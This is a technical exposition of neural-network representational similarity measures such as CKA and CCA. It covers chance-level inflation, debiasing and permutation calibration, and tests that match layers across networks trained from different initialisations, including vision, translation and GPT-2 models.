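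*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) applies a similar idea to brains, using repeated recordings to find which dimensions of a response are reproducible. On average, the first three dimensions held 88.6 per cent of the total weight, so a model could predict well while missing most of the other dimensions. Networks pretrained on ImageNet recovered a broader range of dimensions than networks without pretraining, even when both had the same held-out accuracy.

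## Chance similarity in centred kernel alignment and its correction

CKA fits no weights, and the theorem about full-rank representations does not apply to it. However, two unrelated representations get a positive CKA score, which rises towards 1 as the layers widen.

### Why unrelated Gram matrices look alike

Suppose X and Y each have p features, with independent random values of mean 0 and variance 1. Each diagonal entry of XXᵀ is the inner product of an example with itself, a sum of p squares that is about p. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of p products that are as often negative as positive, so its typical size is √p. Dividing the matrix by p gives values near 1 on the diagonal and typical sizes of about 1/√p elsewhere, or 0.01 with 10,000 features. The matrix is then close to the identity, and so is YYᵀ/p. The two matrices are similar only because, in both networks, each example resembles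 itself more than it resembles any other.

The average score follows from the feature version of the formula. YᵀX has p1p2 entries, each the inner product of two unrelated columns. After centring, the square of each entry averages n − 1, so ‖YᵀX‖² averages (n − 1)p1p2. By a similar count, ‖XᵀX‖² averages (n − 1)p1(n + p1). Dividing gives

CKA ≈ √( p1/(n + p1) · p2/(n + p2) ),

which is p/(n + p) when both layers have p features.

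This inflation also affects scores between layers that really are similar. Gröger, Wen and Brbić, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, consider two layers in which each feature of X has the same correlation with its counterpart in Y. With unlimited examples, CKA would equal the square of that correlation, written r here. They prove that if n is fixed and p grows, the score approaches 1 whatever the value of r. Extending the count above to this case gives an average score of about r + (1 − r) · p/(n + p).

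| Features in each layer (1,000 examples) | Unrelated layers | Layers with a true CKA of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

With 10,000 features, the two cases differ by only 0.02. CKA is still less badly affected than regression. At p = n − 1, regression's in-sample R² reaches 1, while the CKA baseline is about 0.5.

### Why effective dimension matters more than width

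The formula assumes that every direction has the same variance, which is far from true of real layers. For normally distributed features with unequal variances, the same calculation gives a baseline of R/(n + R), where R is the participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions. Suppose a layer has 10,000 features and the variance of its i-th principal component is proportional to 1/i. Its participation ratio is 58, so with 1,000 examples the baseline is 0.055, compared with 0.91 if the variances were equal. Two layers with the same number of units can therefore have very different baselines.

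One can also calculate the baseline from the recorded activations, without assuming any distribution. If we keep X fixed and average CKA over every possible ordering of the rows of Y, the result is exactly

√(R_X R_Y) / (n − 1),

where R_X and R_Y are the participation ratios of the two matrices as recorded. In the four-example case from earlier sections, both ratios are 20²/328, or 1.22, so the baseline is 0.41. The actual CKA of 0.12 is well below it. Of the 24 possible orderings, eight give 0.12, eight give 0.35 and eight give 0.74, so the true pairing ties for the lowest score.

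### Removing each example's comparison with itself

The diagonal entries account for almost all of the chance similarity. For unrelated layers of p features, the n products of matching diagonal entries add up to about np², which is roughly the whole average of the CKA numerator. The off-diagonal products cancel on average. The obvious remedy is to set both diagonals to zero, but ordinary centring uses the diagonal entries when it adjusts the others. Song and colleagues derived an estimator of HSIC that avoids this problem. If K₀ and L₀ are the Gram matrices with zeros on their diagonals, it is

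[ tr(K₀L₀) + (1ᵀK₀1)(1ᵀL₀1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK₀L₀1 / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3)).

The first term adds up the products of matching entries, and the other two do the centring. For a fixed set of features, the estimator's average over random samples of examples equals the HSIC that unlimited examples would give. Kornblith and colleagues used it for all three HSIC terms in the CKA formula, which gives debiased CKA. Debiased CKA averages about 0 for unrelated representations and can be negative. In the four-example case it is −1, its lowest possible value.

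Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the correction on pairs of random matrices with 1,024 examples. One matrix had 1,024 features, and the other had between 10 and 250,000. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of features, while debiased CKA stayed near 0. Murphy and colleagues write that random data can raise ordinary CKA to its maximum, but this requires both matrices to have many more features than examples. With one matrix fixed at 1,024 features, ordinary CKA rises from 0.07 to 0.71 according to the formula above.

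They then compared two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain recordings from people looking at photographs. The recordings were functional MRI for 720 images and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, for 1,854 images. As controls, they shuffled the brain responses or replaced them with random numbers.

Ordinary CKA was high for the random numbers. Shuffling the responses lowered it only slightly in the MRI data and did not lower it in the MEG data. Debiased CKA was about 0 for both controls. With the responses in their true order, it was small but positive in the MRI data and showed no similarity in the MEG data. It also showed a known pattern that was not visible in the ordinary scores, in which early visual areas best match early layers and later areas best match later ones.

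The ordinary score is especially misleading when comparing brain regions of different sizes. The primary visual area, V1, had 997 voxels on average and the left fusiform face area had 112. If voxels were independent, chance alone would give V1 about twice the score of the face area for any network layer.

Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA partly detects a general structure in brain data, because shuffled recordings and random numbers got different scores. The shuffling formula provides a simpler explanation for this difference. Shuffling the rows of a recording leaves its participation ratio, and so the baseline, unchanged. Random numbers have a higher participation ratio, and so a higher baseline, because they vary equally in all directions, whereas neighbouring voxels tend to vary together.

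Some recent studies use debiased CKA as standard. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, used it to compare a language model with a vision model on 1,024 captioned images. Averaging the language model's internal states over the text it generated about each image gave an alignment of 0.410 with the vision model, while averaging them over the prompt containing the caption gave 0.184. Both averages have the same number of features, but ordinary CKA could still have given them different baselines, because their participation ratios may differ.

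### When the recorded neurons are only a sample

Debiased CKA treats the recorded features as the whole representation. This is reasonable for an artificial network, where one can record every unit, but a brain recording captures only a small fraction of the neurons in a region. Sampling neurons lowers CKA. The term ‖XᵀX‖² in the denominator sums the squared inner products of all pairs of neurons, including each neuron with itself, and these self-pairs make the term too large. The numerator has no self-pairs because the two systems have no neurons in common.

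Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, analysed this bias. With many neurons and many examples, Xiong and colleagues express it as

measured CKA ≈ true CKA / √( (1 + R_X/p1)(1 + R_Y/p2) ),

where R_X and R_Y now describe the responses of the full populations to the chosen examples. Suppose a region has a participation ratio of 50 and we record 50 of its neurons. If we compare it with a fully recorded network, the measured score is 1/√2 of the true one, so a true CKA of 0.6 appears as 0.42.

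This formula gives a second interpretation of the earlier result for random data. If n examples produce independent responses in an unlimited population of neurons, both full Gram matrices are proportional to the identity and the true CKA is 1. With p neurons from each population, the measured score is about 1/(1 + n/p), which equals p/(n + p). A score of 0.5 is therefore too high if the recorded neurons are the whole population and the examples are a sample, because it would fall to 0 with unlimited examples, but too low if the examples are fixed and the neurons are a sample, because it would rise to 1 with unlimited neurons. The right correction depends on which population the score should describe.

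Chun and colleagues correct for both kinds of sampling. They keep the Song estimator for the numerator, and in the denominator they average it over pairs of different neurons:

(1/(p(p − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} HSIC_u(xᵢxᵢᵀ, xⱼxⱼᵀ),

where xᵢ holds the responses of neuron i and HSIC_u is the Song estimator. In recordings from the visual areas V1, V4 and IT, conventional estimates were too low, particularly for high-dimensional representations. The corrected scores gave a more consistent picture and showed more clearly how the areas separate object categories.

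Applying this correction to a fully recorded network can be misleading. Gröger and colleagues tested it on artificial representations that combined a shared signal with independent noise. The corrected score stayed close to 1 at every width, far above debiased CKA, which they attribute to a mismatch between the correction and their data. Noise that is independent in each feature would average out over an unlimited population, leaving only the shared signal, for which CKA is 1. The correction therefore removes noise that is part of the representation in a fully recorded network.

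*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) explains the same loss through principal components. When neurons are few, the components of the sample differ from those of the population. A population component appears almost unchanged in the sample if its variance exceeds a threshold that depends on n/p. Below the threshold, it mixes with many others, and no single sample component resembles it. Since CKA and CCA both add up the overlaps between components, both scores fall. Kang and colleagues confirmed the theory on a ResNet18 layer by comparing the full layer with random samples of its neurons. CKA dropped steeply when the samples were small.

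To reverse the loss, they assume that the population's variances follow a power law and estimate its rate of decay from the recorded variances. This rate determines how much the components have mixed on average. The algorithm then searches for the population overlaps, each between 0 and 1, that would best reproduce the observed overlaps after this mixing.

Unlike a single corrected score, the method shows which components two systems share. However, it depends on the power law, and unless neurons greatly outnumber examples, it can recover only the leading components because the rest are too thoroughly mixed.

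### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Each debiasing formula applies to only one metric. Gröger and colleagues propose a procedure that applies to any metric and compares the observed score with the scores obtained when examples are deliberately mismatched.

1. Compute the score s for X and Y with the rows in their true order.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, leave X as it is, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
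3. Sort the observed score together with the shuffled ones. For a 5 per cent significance level and 200 shuffles, the threshold τ is the 191st smallest of the 201 scores.
4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as s, add 1 and divide by 201. This is the P-value.
5. If s is below τ, report 0. Otherwise report (s − τ) / (1 − τ), which leaves a perfect score at 1.

If X and Y are unrelated, the true order is one more random order, so s exceeds τ at most 5 per cent of the time. This holds for any number of examples and any distribution of activations, provided the examples are interchangeable. Frames from the same video, for instance, are not, so one would have to keep them together or shuffle them only among themselves.

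The final rescaling also approximately reverses the inflation of CKA by chance. In the table above, layers with a true CKA of 0.25 and 1,000 features scored 0.625, against a baseline of 0.5. Subtracting the baseline and dividing by one minus the baseline gives 0.125/0.5, or 0.25. The threshold τ is slightly higher than the average baseline, so calibrated scores are slightly lower than this calculation gives. In simulations, they closely matched debiased CKA.

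Gröger and colleagues also tested the procedure on vision networks that differed mainly in width, using the same 1,024 images. The threshold rose with the combined width of the two layers (correlation 0.88). The procedure takes little computation because shuffling examples only reorders the entries of a Gram matrix. With 200 shuffles, calibrating the linear CKA of one pair of layers took 20 milliseconds on an old graphics card. CCA and Procrustes take longer because each shuffle requires a new matrix decomposition.

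Calibration removes only similarity that remains after shuffling, so it does not correct for structure that both networks get from the inputs. Xiong and colleagues point out that it also does not correct for unrecorded neurons.

The simulations with unrelated data also show that chance affects each metric differently.

| Metric | Score for unrelated data as p increases |
|---|---|
| Linear and RBF CKA | Rises towards 1 |
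| Mean CCA correlation | Peaks near p = n, then falls roughly as n/p |
| PWCCA | Approaches its maximum once p reaches about n |
| SVCCA | Changes little |
| RSA | Stays near 0 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Stays near k/(n − 1) |

Mean CCA is unreliable for very wide layers, even though its chance baseline falls. In these layers, the n − 1 correlations that can be above 0 are all 1, and the average falls only because their sum is divided by p. The baseline for SVCCA changes little because Gröger and colleagues kept a small, fixed number of components. The usual rule of keeping 99 per cent of the variance would retain more components in a wider layer of noise, so the SVCCA baseline would rise.

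Nearest-neighbour overlap is the average fraction of an example's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks. Two random lists of k from the other n − 1 examples share k²/(n − 1) members on average, or a fraction k/(n − 1) of each list. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, this fraction is about 0.01, whatever the width of the networks.

### Searching over many layers

Researchers often do not know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. The highest of many chance scores is above their average. Gröger and colleagues show that if a single chance score has mean μ and typical variation σ, the average maximum over M pairs is at most μ + 3σ√(log M). Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, and two with 40 layers each give 1,600, so deeper networks have more opportunities for a high score by chance.

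In simulated pairs of unrelated networks, with 2 to 128 layers each and eight times as many features as examples, the highest CKA between any two layers increased with depth. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum did not correct this, because the maximum still came from the pair that was most similar by chance.

The calibration should include the search for the highest score. For each shuffle, one applies the same new order to every layer of the second network, recomputes all the scores and records the highest. One then compares the observed maximum with these maxima. Using the same order for all layers preserves the correlations between neighbouring layers, which reduce the number of effectively independent comparisons.

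With many examples, searching for the best-matching layer may raise the linear CKA score only slightly, because the chance score varies by only about √2/n between shuffles, or 0.001 with 1,000 examples, unless a few examples dominate. The search is likely to have a larger effect when layers differ in effective dimension. It then favours the layers with the highest average chance scores, which need not be the most similar ones.

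### A second look at convergence between vision and language

These corrections change the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. One piece of evidence was that better-performing language models were more similar to vision models. But larger models also tend to be wider and deeper, and both raise chance similarity.

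Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text from Wikipedia. The layers had 0.19 to 8 times as many features as there were examples. For each pair, they took the highest score over all layers, then correlated these scores with a ranking of the language models by capability.

| Metric | Correlation with capability, before calibration | After calibration |
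|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models were still more similar than chance according to both CKA and neighbour overlap, but the increase in CKA with capability largely disappeared. Gröger and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of convergence in global geometry. This is somewhat too strong for linear CKA, since a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. However, the 204 pairs involve only 12 language models, so the correlation is less certain than the number of pairs suggests. The result is clearer for debiased CKA, whose correlation with capability was 0.65 before calibration and vanished afterwards. Debiasing,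 the standard correction for a single pair of layers, was therefore not enough in an analysis that searched over layers.

The neighbour results support a narrower form of convergence, in which models increasingly place the same examples close together. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They found the same pattern for video and language, but neighbour overlap rose clearly with the language model's capability only when the video model was large.

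They also argue that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are, because RBF CKA with a very small bandwidth showed no similarity after calibration. This evidence is weaker. The raw scores were near 1, as happens when the bandwidth is so small that both Gram matrices are nearly the identity. Such matrices contain little information about distances, so the test could easily have missed real agreement.

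### Why CKA has no unbiased estimator

Debiased CKA is a ratio of unbiased estimates, and such a ratio is generally biased. Xiong and colleagues prove that when neurons are a random sample, no estimator of CKA can be unbiased in all cases.

Their proof uses two response patterns, √2 cos(2πu) and √2 cos(4πu), where the input u is a random number between 0 and 1. The patterns are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Every neuron in the first system has the first pattern. In the second system, a share θ of the neurons has the first pattern and the rest have the second. The numerator of the true CKA is θ, and the second system's size is √(θ² + (1 − θ)²), so

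CKA = θ / √(θ² + (1 − θ)²).

Now suppose an experimenter records p neurons from the second system. The only information about θ is how many of them have the first pattern, and the probability of finding j such neurons is

(p choose j) θʲ(1 − θ)ᵖ⁻ʲ.

An estimator assigns a value to each count j, so its average is the sum of those values weighted by these probabilities, which is a polynomial in θ. The true CKA contains a square root that no polynomial can match over a range of values of θ, so every estimator must be wrong on average for some θ. For example, the true CKA is 0.71 when θ = 0.5. If the experimenter records one neuron's responses to unlimited inputs, ordinary CKA is 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its average is 0.5.

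The same construction shows that the squared Procrustes distance, which here equals 2 − 2√θ, has no unbiased estimator. The proof does not show that the bias is large, and the bias can become very small with enough neurons.

### The centred kernel distance

A sum of unbiased estimates is unbiased, so Xiong and colleagues can estimate the square of their centred kernel distance without bias. If K and L are the centred Gram matrices, each divided by its number of neurons, the squared distance is

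HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L).

They estimate the first two terms with the correction for examples and neurons by Chun and colleagues, and the third with the Song estimator. They also prove a bound on the variance of the result. Let D be the true distance and let ε = 1/n + 1/p1 + 1/p2. The variance is at most a constant times

D²ε + ε².

When the representations differ substantially, the first term dominates and the typical error shrinks in proportion to √ε. When they are nearly identical, the second term dominates and the error shrinks faster, in proportion to ε. The rate does not depend on the number of input dimensions, so complex photographs do not inherently require far larger samples than simple patterns.

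With 1,000 images and 100 neurons in each system, ε is 0.021. Showing ten times as many images reduces it only to 0.0201, while recording twice as many neurons reduces it to 0.011. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the numbers of images and neurons about equal, if costs allow. They found the pattern predicted by the bound in random networks, networks trained on ImageNet, and recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys. When they ranked the similarities among four networks and six brain recordings, balanced samples did about as well as or better than samples with ten times as many images but fewer neurons, or the reverse.

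If noise in the recordings is independent across neurons, the estimator remains unbiased even when the animal sees each image only once. However, neurons often fluctuate together, which creates a bias that more images or neurons cannot remove. Showing each image twice removes this bias, because responses can then be multiplied only across different presentations.

In the same comparison of networks and brain recordings, this distance reproduced the ranking more accurately than CKA did when samples were small. Xiong and colleagues suggest that CKA needs more data because it must also estimate the scale of each representation to divide by it.

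The disadvantage is that the distance depends on scale. If Y is a copy of X with every activation doubled, CKA is 1, but Y's Gram matrix is four times as large as X's, and the distance between them is three times the size of X's Gram matrix. The scale of a layer's activations in an artificial network is often arbitrary. Scaling each centred Gram matrix to unit size would remove the dependence, but the squared distance would then equal 2 − 2 CKA, and the bias would return.

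## Finding the same layer in networks trained from different initialisations

A similarity score can be well above chance without showing which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another. Kornblith and colleagues devised a test of this with a known answer. If two networks differ only in their initialisation, each layer of the first should be most similar to the layer in the same position in the second. If a metric often gives a different layer the highest score, there is little reason to trust it on networks whose layers have no known correspondence.

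### Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small 10-layer convolutional network, which reached an average accuracy of 89.4 per cent. For each layer of each copy, they found the layer with the highest similarity score in each of the other nine copies. They left out the last layer, which outputs the class scores, so each copy had nine candidate layers and random guessing would pick the matching one 11.1 per cent of the time. For regression and PWCCA, which are asymmetric, they added the scores for the two directions.

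| Metric | Correct matches (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 of the median distance | 99.3 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 | 80.6 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 |
| Random guessing | 11.1 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 |
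| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 |

Ninety ordered pairs of nine-layer networks give 810 layers to match, and linear CKA matched all but about six correctly. PWCCA did no better than guessing. Mean CCA did far worse than guessing, so it must have systematically scored the wrong layers higher. In 2021, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt reported a related problem with CCA, which is that differences between initialisations can outweigh differences between layers.

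Linear HSIC, the unnormalised form of CKA, identified the corresponding layer only 22.2 per cent of the time, even though it fits no weights and so cannot overfit. A layer with large activations tends to get a high HSIC with every other layer.

The agreement CKA finds between networks includes how they arrange images of the same class, as well as how well they separate the ten classes. Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA within each class, using a wider network of similar design, and averaged the results. The averaged scores were similar to those for all images together.

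### Transformers trained to translate

A second test in the same paper had a very different outcome. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to translate English into German. The part that reads the English sentence has 12 sublayers, alternating between self-attention, which combines information from different words, and feed-forward processing, which treats each word separately. The examples were 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words) from 3,000 sentences.

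Each sublayer normalises each token's activations, multiplies each feature by a learned scale factor, applies the attention or feed-forward step, and adds the result to the sublayer's original input, which is called the residual connection. One can record activations after any of these four operations. With 12 candidates, random guessing would succeed 8.3 per cent of the time.

| Metric (correct matches, %) | After normalisation | After scaling | After attention or feed-forward | After residual connection |
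|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 | 80.8 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 90.0 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 | 76.5 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| Linear regression | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| PWCCA | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
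| CCA, mean squared correlation | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| CCA, mean correlation | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |

Mean squared CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four positions, although it had done no better than guessing on the convolutional networks. RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.4 was the most accurate at three positions, and PWCCA was the most accurate at the fourth.

The scaling step directly tests whether stretches carry information. Multiplying each feature by its own factor is an invertible linear change, so it leaves the CCA results unchanged, but linear CKA improved from 78.6 to 95.6 per cent. The learned factors must therefore have differed between sublayers in a way that was consistent across initialisations. At this position, CKA also showed that attention sublayers resembled other attention sublayers more than feed-forward ones, which CCA could not detect. This supports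 the argument that the variances in a representation are partly learned.

CCA outperforms linear CKA and regression after the residual connection. There, each representation is the sum of all earlier sublayers' outputs, so neighbouring representations differ by only one sublayer's output. If that output is small compared with the sum, it will barely affect a metric that weights directions by variance. This would explain why accuracy fell to 36.9 per cent for regression and 73.6 for linear CKA, but stayed at 95.2 for mean squared CCA, which weights all directions equally. SVCCA, which discards small components, also lost accuracy.

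### How much of the contrast is overfitting

CCA may have had too few examples for the convolutional layers, which would explain the contrast. Checking this requires the number of features in each layer, which depends on how Kornblith and colleagues arranged the activations. They do not say explicitly, but they appear to have flattened each image's activations into one long row. Treating each position as a separate example would have given layers with different grid sizes different numbers of rows, making them impossible to compare. Raghu and colleagues recommend flattening for this case, and the remark by Kornblith and colleagues that some convolutional layers have more units than there are training images also implies it. Had they averaged each channel over positions instead, no layer would have had more than 64 features, and overfitting would have been negligible.

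The following table assumes flattening and uses the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images on which the paper compared the metrics. The paper does not give the Transformer's width, so the last row uses 512 features, the standard size in the original Transformer design.

| Layers | Features | Features per example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 | 0.33 |
| 3 to 5 | 32 × 16 × 16 = 8,192 | 0.16 |
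| 6 | 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 | 0.08 |
| 7 and 8 | 64 × 6 × 6 = 2,304 | 0.05 |
| 9 (average pooling) | 64 | 0.001 |
| Each Transformer sublayer | 512 | 0.007 |

The third column is also the null baseline for the mean squared CCA correlation when the layer is the wider of the two. Differences in this baseline between layers can produce wrong matches. Suppose that, with unlimited images, layer 7 would score 0.60 with its true counterpart and 0.45 with layer 1 of the other network. With 50,000 images, overfitting raises the first score to about 0.62 and the second to about 0.63, so layer 1 becomes the best match. All sublayers in the Transformer have the same width, so overfitting raises all candidates' scores in the same way and should not change their order.

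However, overfitting cannot explain all the errors. When CCA compares layer 1 or 2 with any other layer, the wider layer in the pair always has 16,384 features, so the baseline is the same for all nine candidates. If overfitting were the only problem, CCA would match layers 1 and 2 correctly and its accuracy would be at least two in nine, or 22 per cent, but its accuracy using the mean squared correlation was only 10.6 per cent.

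Much of the remaining error probably comes from the layers' unequal widths. CCA averages over the features of the narrower layer, so it measures how much of that layer the wider one contains. Layer 9 averages each channel of layer 8 over the image, so if layer 8 is recorded after its ReLU, every feature of layer 9 is a weighted sum of layer 8's features. Layer 8 of a second network must therefore predict layer 9 of the first at least as well as the second network's own layer 9 does. This means CCA can never score the correct match for layer 9 higher than it scores layer 8, however many images are used. A wide layer can also score higher with a narrow layer, whose few directions are easy to find in it, than with its own counterpart. This would help explain why mean CCA fell so far below chance.

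Regression has the same bias in one direction, but adding the reverse score counteracts it, because 64 features can usually reproduce only part of a layer with thousands. This may help explain why regression did better than CCA, as may regression's weighting by variance. SVCCA reduces the number of features by dropping small components, but no threshold revealed the layer structure, which suggests that overfitting is not the whole problem.

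The Transformer has both fewer features per example and layers of equal width, so the two tests cannot show how much each factor contributed. Repeating the convolutional test with held-out scores, or with increasing numbers of images, would help, but Kornblith and colleagues report neither. Their figure of 99.3 per cent is strong evidence that CKA can compare layers of different widths. It is much weaker evidence against flexible metrics in general, because several of them matched or outperformed linear CKA when the widths were equal.

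The same hidden difference can affect later comparisons of metrics. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) flattened each image's activations into one example for linear CKA, but treated every position as a separate example for PWCCA and Procrustes. For a layer with 64 channels at 8 by 8 positions and 10,000 images, CKA would have 4,096 features and 10,000 examples, whereas PWCCA would have 64 features and 640,000 examples. Treating positions as examples protects PWCCA from overfitting, but the two metrics then measure different representations.

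### Later tests on language models

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* repeated the matching test on five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, language models with 12 and 24 layers. It compared the running totals after each layer, so all candidate layers within a model had the same width.

| Metric (correct matches, %) | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8 | 4 |
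| Linear regression | 16 | 7 |
| SVCCA | 50 | 44 |
| Linear CKA | 69 | 61 |
| Relative representations | 87 | 78 |
| ITDA | 88 | 89 |

Relative representations describe each example by its cosine similarities to a fixed, random set of other examples in the same network. ITDA builds a dictionary for each layer by going through tokens and adding those whose activations the existing dictionary reconstructs badly. The similarity score for two layers is the number of tokens that appear in both dictionaries divided by the number that appear in either. Both methods, like CKA, compare networks without fitting one to the other.

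Regression was the weakest metric on running totals in GPT-2, as in the translation models. SVCCA was slightly more accurate than linear CKA at this position in the translation models but clearly less accurate in GPT-2. Neither metric is reliably better at telling apart layers of equal width.

Matching shows which layer is closest, but not how similar it is. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) measured this similarity in small language models, with five initialisations for each type of training text, compared on 243 sentences from a brain-imaging dataset. Mean CKA between initialisations was 0.90 for models trained on simple English stories, 0.81 for C code and 0.71 for Python code.

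Chance similarity does not explain this order. The participation ratios reached about 26, 30 and 41 respectively, which corresponds to shuffled baselines of at most 0.11, 0.12 and 0.17, so chance would give the Python models higher similarity. More likely, the models trained on code agreed less because English sentences were unfamiliar to them. They might agree more closely on code.

Initialisation can also change the representation a network learns. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 whose final representation had only two features. Images of the same class formed a cluster, and the clusters for trucks and automobiles were always neighbours, but some other clusters changed places from one training run to the next, even though the classifiers performed about equally well. With two features and thousands of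 images, overfitting and chance similarity are negligible, so the representations did differ. Such a narrow layer is unusual, though, and in the same study's experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations. Morcos and colleagues also found this effect of width.

### Blocks of layers that CKA cannot tell apart

The networks in the original matching test were small. In very wide or deep networks, a few images with similar backgrounds can dominate long runs of layers, giving those layers almost identical CKA scores. This block structure makes matching difficult in two ways. Within a network, no layer in the block stands out from its neighbours. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* found that the blocks also differed between initialisations, while layers outside them were reasonably similar, even in networks of different widths and depths.

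When the first principal component holds nearly all the variance in both layers, CKA is close to the squared correlation between the two first components. If one tenth of the images dominate the first network and a different tenth dominate the second, that correlation is about −0.11 and CKA is about 0.01. Within each network, CKA between layers of the block would be close to 1.

Blocks appear when a network is large relative to its training set. Networks too narrow to have a block when trained on all of CIFAR-10 developed one when trained on fewer images. Nguyen and colleagues also found blocks in networks trained on medical images of tissue, and images with a clear pink background dominated one of these networks.

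A block of similar layers on a CKA map can correctly indicate that those layers add little. Kornblith and colleagues made a convolutional network deeper by repeating its layers eight times, and found that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. The accuracy of classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving less than halfway through the network, and the whole network reached 91.3 per cent, compared with 93.9 per cent for the original. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* similarly found that deleting some layers within a block had little effect on accuracy.

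A CKA map cannot show whether two networks with the same pattern of layers contain the same information. Nguyen and colleagues followed a 110-layer network through 300 passes over the training data. Some of the pattern was visible after the first pass, and it changed little after the twentieth, but the images that dominated the block kept changing until much later. The same limit applies to *Logic Before Language* (2026), which drew a separate map for each of three training runs of a language model and found very little difference between them. This result shows that the layers of each model relate to one another in a similar way, but not that a given layer represents the same things in all three.

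Nguyen and colleagues reduced the blocks by randomly altering the colours of the training images, by adding a penalty whenever a layer's first principal component accounted for more than 20 per cent of its variance, or by starting from a network pretrained on other data. The penalty and the pretraining also made networks with different initialisations more alike, so at least part of the difference between such networks depends on how they are trained.

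### Untrained networks that look alike

Two networks can also get a high CKA score without having learned anything, because images with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in a network's first layers, whatever its weights. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared the first layers of image networks. Two networks with random weights had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a network trained on ImageNet and a version of it trained further on CIFAR-10. The comparison used only 20 images, so chance similarity may also have contributed.

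Their remedy is to subtract from each Gram matrix the part that the input explains. If K₀ is the Gram matrix of the raw images and K is that of a layer, the corrected matrix is

K − αK₀, with α = ⟨K₀, K⟩ / ⟨K₀, K₀⟩,

where the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. This is a regression of one table on the other. The result may not be a valid Gram matrix, so Cui and colleagues remove its negative eigenvalues before computing CKA. The corrected score keeps CKA's invariance to rotation and overall scale.

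Suppose the centred Gram matrices of two layers each have a cosine of 0.9 with that of the input. If they share nothing else, their CKA is still 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, which the correction reduces to 0. If their CKA were 0.90, the corrected score would be (0.90 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or 0.47, before the adjustment for negative eigenvalues. In the demonstration, the correction lowered the score of the random networks to 0.43 and that of the trained networks to 0.72, which put them in the expected order.

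Cui and colleagues then compared a network trained on ImageNet with each of 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and checked whether the scores exceeded the range for 50 pairs of random networks. Averaged over the eight blocks of layers, CKA distinguished 24 per cent of the trained pairs from random ones, and corrected CKA distinguished 50 per cent. For RSA, the correction raised the figure from 2 to 25 per cent. The correction helped most in the third and fourth blocks, where corrected CKA distinguished every trained pair and ordinary CKA distinguished none. In the last four blocks, no metric distinguished any, perhaps because the two datasets contain different classes.

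The correction is appropriate when one wants to know what training has added, but it removes the real resemblance between trained layers that preserve the geometry of their input. It also assumes that the input contributes linearly and additively to the Gram matrix. Cui and colleagues tested this assumption and found that nonlinear terms did not improve the fit.

Input structure also affects how to interpret the matching test. If each layer preserves less of the input's geometry than the one before, a metric could match layers by depth even in untrained networks. Kornblith and colleagues plotted CKA between untrained networks but did not report how often it matched their layers. They did find that trained networks were much more similar to each other than to untrained ones, so the architecture and images alone do not fully explain the similarity between trained networks.

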